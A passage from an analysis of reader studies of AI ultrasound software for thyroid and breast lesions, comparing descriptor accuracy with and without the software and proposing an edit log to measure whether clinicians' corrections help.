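| Echogenicity | 70.0 | 77.4 | 68.2 |
| Shape | 86.4 | 90.8 | 93.4 |
| Margin | 57.3 | 73.5 | 58.4 |
| Echogenic foci | 71.1 | 75.2 | 70.3 |
| TI-RADS level | 51.1 | 60.0 | 63.8 |

Of the five descriptors for each nodule, the software alone got an average of 1.23 wrong and the radiologists alone got 1.35 wrong. Radiologists using the software got 0.98 wrong. If they started from the software's values, their changes removed more errors than they added. The most striking result was for margin. The software and the radiologists were each right less than 60 per cent of the time alone, but radiologists using the software were right 73.5 per cent of the time. They seem to have been fairly good at telling when the software's value for margin was better than their own.

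This result is unusually encouraging for concept override because 18 radiologists, rather than a program, made the corrections. But despite the better findings, the radiologists with SMART-T agreed with the panel's level less often than the software did alone, although the confidence intervals overlap (56.8 to 63.3 per cent for the radiologists and 60.0 to 67.7 per cent for the software).

One possible explanation is that the points table gives zero points to both smooth and ill-defined margins, so correcting one to the other makes the list of descriptors more accurate without changing the level. Shape and composition can change a nodule's score by several points, and the radiologists were less accurate than the software on both. Another possible explanation is that readers selected the level as well as the descriptors, so some may have chosen a level that didn't match their own findings.

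Readers identified the echo pattern correctly 76.5 per cent of the time without BU-CAD and 66.5 per cent with it. The software alone scored 66.7 per cent. Readers could change its answer, but the simplest explanation for the drop is that they usually didn't. They also read about 40 per cent faster with BU-CAD, which would fit with less checking.

For the other four descriptors, readers using BU-CAD remained more accurate than the software, so they were not accepting all of its suggestions. But the average number of wrong descriptors per lesion rose from 1.17 to 1.27 when they used it. TaiHao reports that readers improved on at least one subcategory of every descriptor, which is consistent with their overall accuracy on echo pattern falling by ten points.

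The same readers became better at recognising cancer, so the benefit probably came from BU-CAD's location marks and score. Readers using SMART-B also improved at detecting cancer, although their descriptor accuracy mostly changed by a point or two in either direction and fell from 94.3 to 89.5 per cent for isoechoic lesions. Readers using SMART-T clearly improved on descriptors but showed no clear gain in detecting cancer.

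### Why these studies can't measure the value of editing

The clearance studies compared clinicians without the software to clinicians with the whole product: location marks, suggested descriptors, a level or score, and the ability to change them. Like the xPath study, they had no group that saw the same findings but could not edit them.

Much of the benefit of Koios DS may come from its AI Adapter, which clinicians can't change by editing descriptors. In a bench test of the thyroid software, reported in the Koios documents, applying the adapter raised physicians' AUC by about 9 per cent, almost entirely through better specificity. That is of the same order as the gain from the whole product in the reader study, although the two tests used different sets of nodules. Allegretto's *AI-based support tool improves decision-making for TI-RADS* describes a study by Lev Barinov's team that also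 tested prefilled descriptors and a risk modifier together. The combination improved diagnosis and saved time, but the result doesn't separate their effects.

The SMART-B study also differed from routine practice because nearly half the lesions were malignant and readers knew they were taking part in a test. A radiologist with many patients waiting might check fewer descriptors.

### A log that would count the edits

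None of these clearance summaries includes data on how often clinicians edited or rejected a descriptor, in the studies or in routine use, or on whether their edits were right. There are outside evaluations of the software's accuracy, such as one of Koios DS at a university hospital, described in Clinical Thyroidology for the Public. It included consecutive patients from June 2021 to December 2022 whose nodules had cell or tissue results. Measuring the value of edits would require records of both the software's first suggestion and the patient's eventual diagnosis.

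The software already holds most of that information. For each lesion, a useful log would keep:

- the software's original value for every descriptor, with the software version and the edition of the lexicon
- the clinician's final value, including the values she left alone
- the level or category before and after each edit, and whether the software or the clinician changed it
- whether she used any optional modifier, such as the AI Adapter
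- a short reason for the edit, such as "misread image", "different definition" or "finding the software can't predict"
- the biopsy result or later scans.

The reasons for edits matter because an edit doesn't always correct an error. When a clinician enters extrathyroidal extension in Koios DS, the entry is always an addition. A radiologist who follows the new BI-RADS manual would have to change SMART-B's "microlobulated" margins every time, even when the software had analyzed the image correctly.

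A count of edits would also miss errors that nobody noticed. The hospital would need experts to label a random sample of lesions without seeing either the software's values or the clinician's. It could then calculate the share of wrong values that clinicians corrected and the share of correct values that they made wrong.

The sample need not be large. If a thyroid product were as accurate as SMART-T, 200 nodules would provide 1,000 descriptor values, about 246 of them wrong. Suppose clinicians corrected 60 per cent of the wrong values and made 5 per cent of the right ones wrong. If the hospital treated the values as independent, it could estimate the 60 per cent to within about 6 percentage points and the 5 per cent to within 2.

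Some edits would reflect clinicians' ordinary inconsistency. In the Koios breast study, readers who saw the same lesions twice without the software classified 13.6 per cent of them differently the second time. The figure was 10.8 per cent when readers used the software both times.

Biopsy results alone would be a biased measure of whether edits help patients. A radiologist who raises a nodule from TR4 to TR5 may send the patient for a biopsy, which soon shows whether she was right. If she lowers it from TR5 to TR4, the patient may not have a biopsy, and a cancer could go undetected. The hospital would have to follow those patients long enough to find such cancers, as See-Mode did for two years with the benign nodules in its own study.
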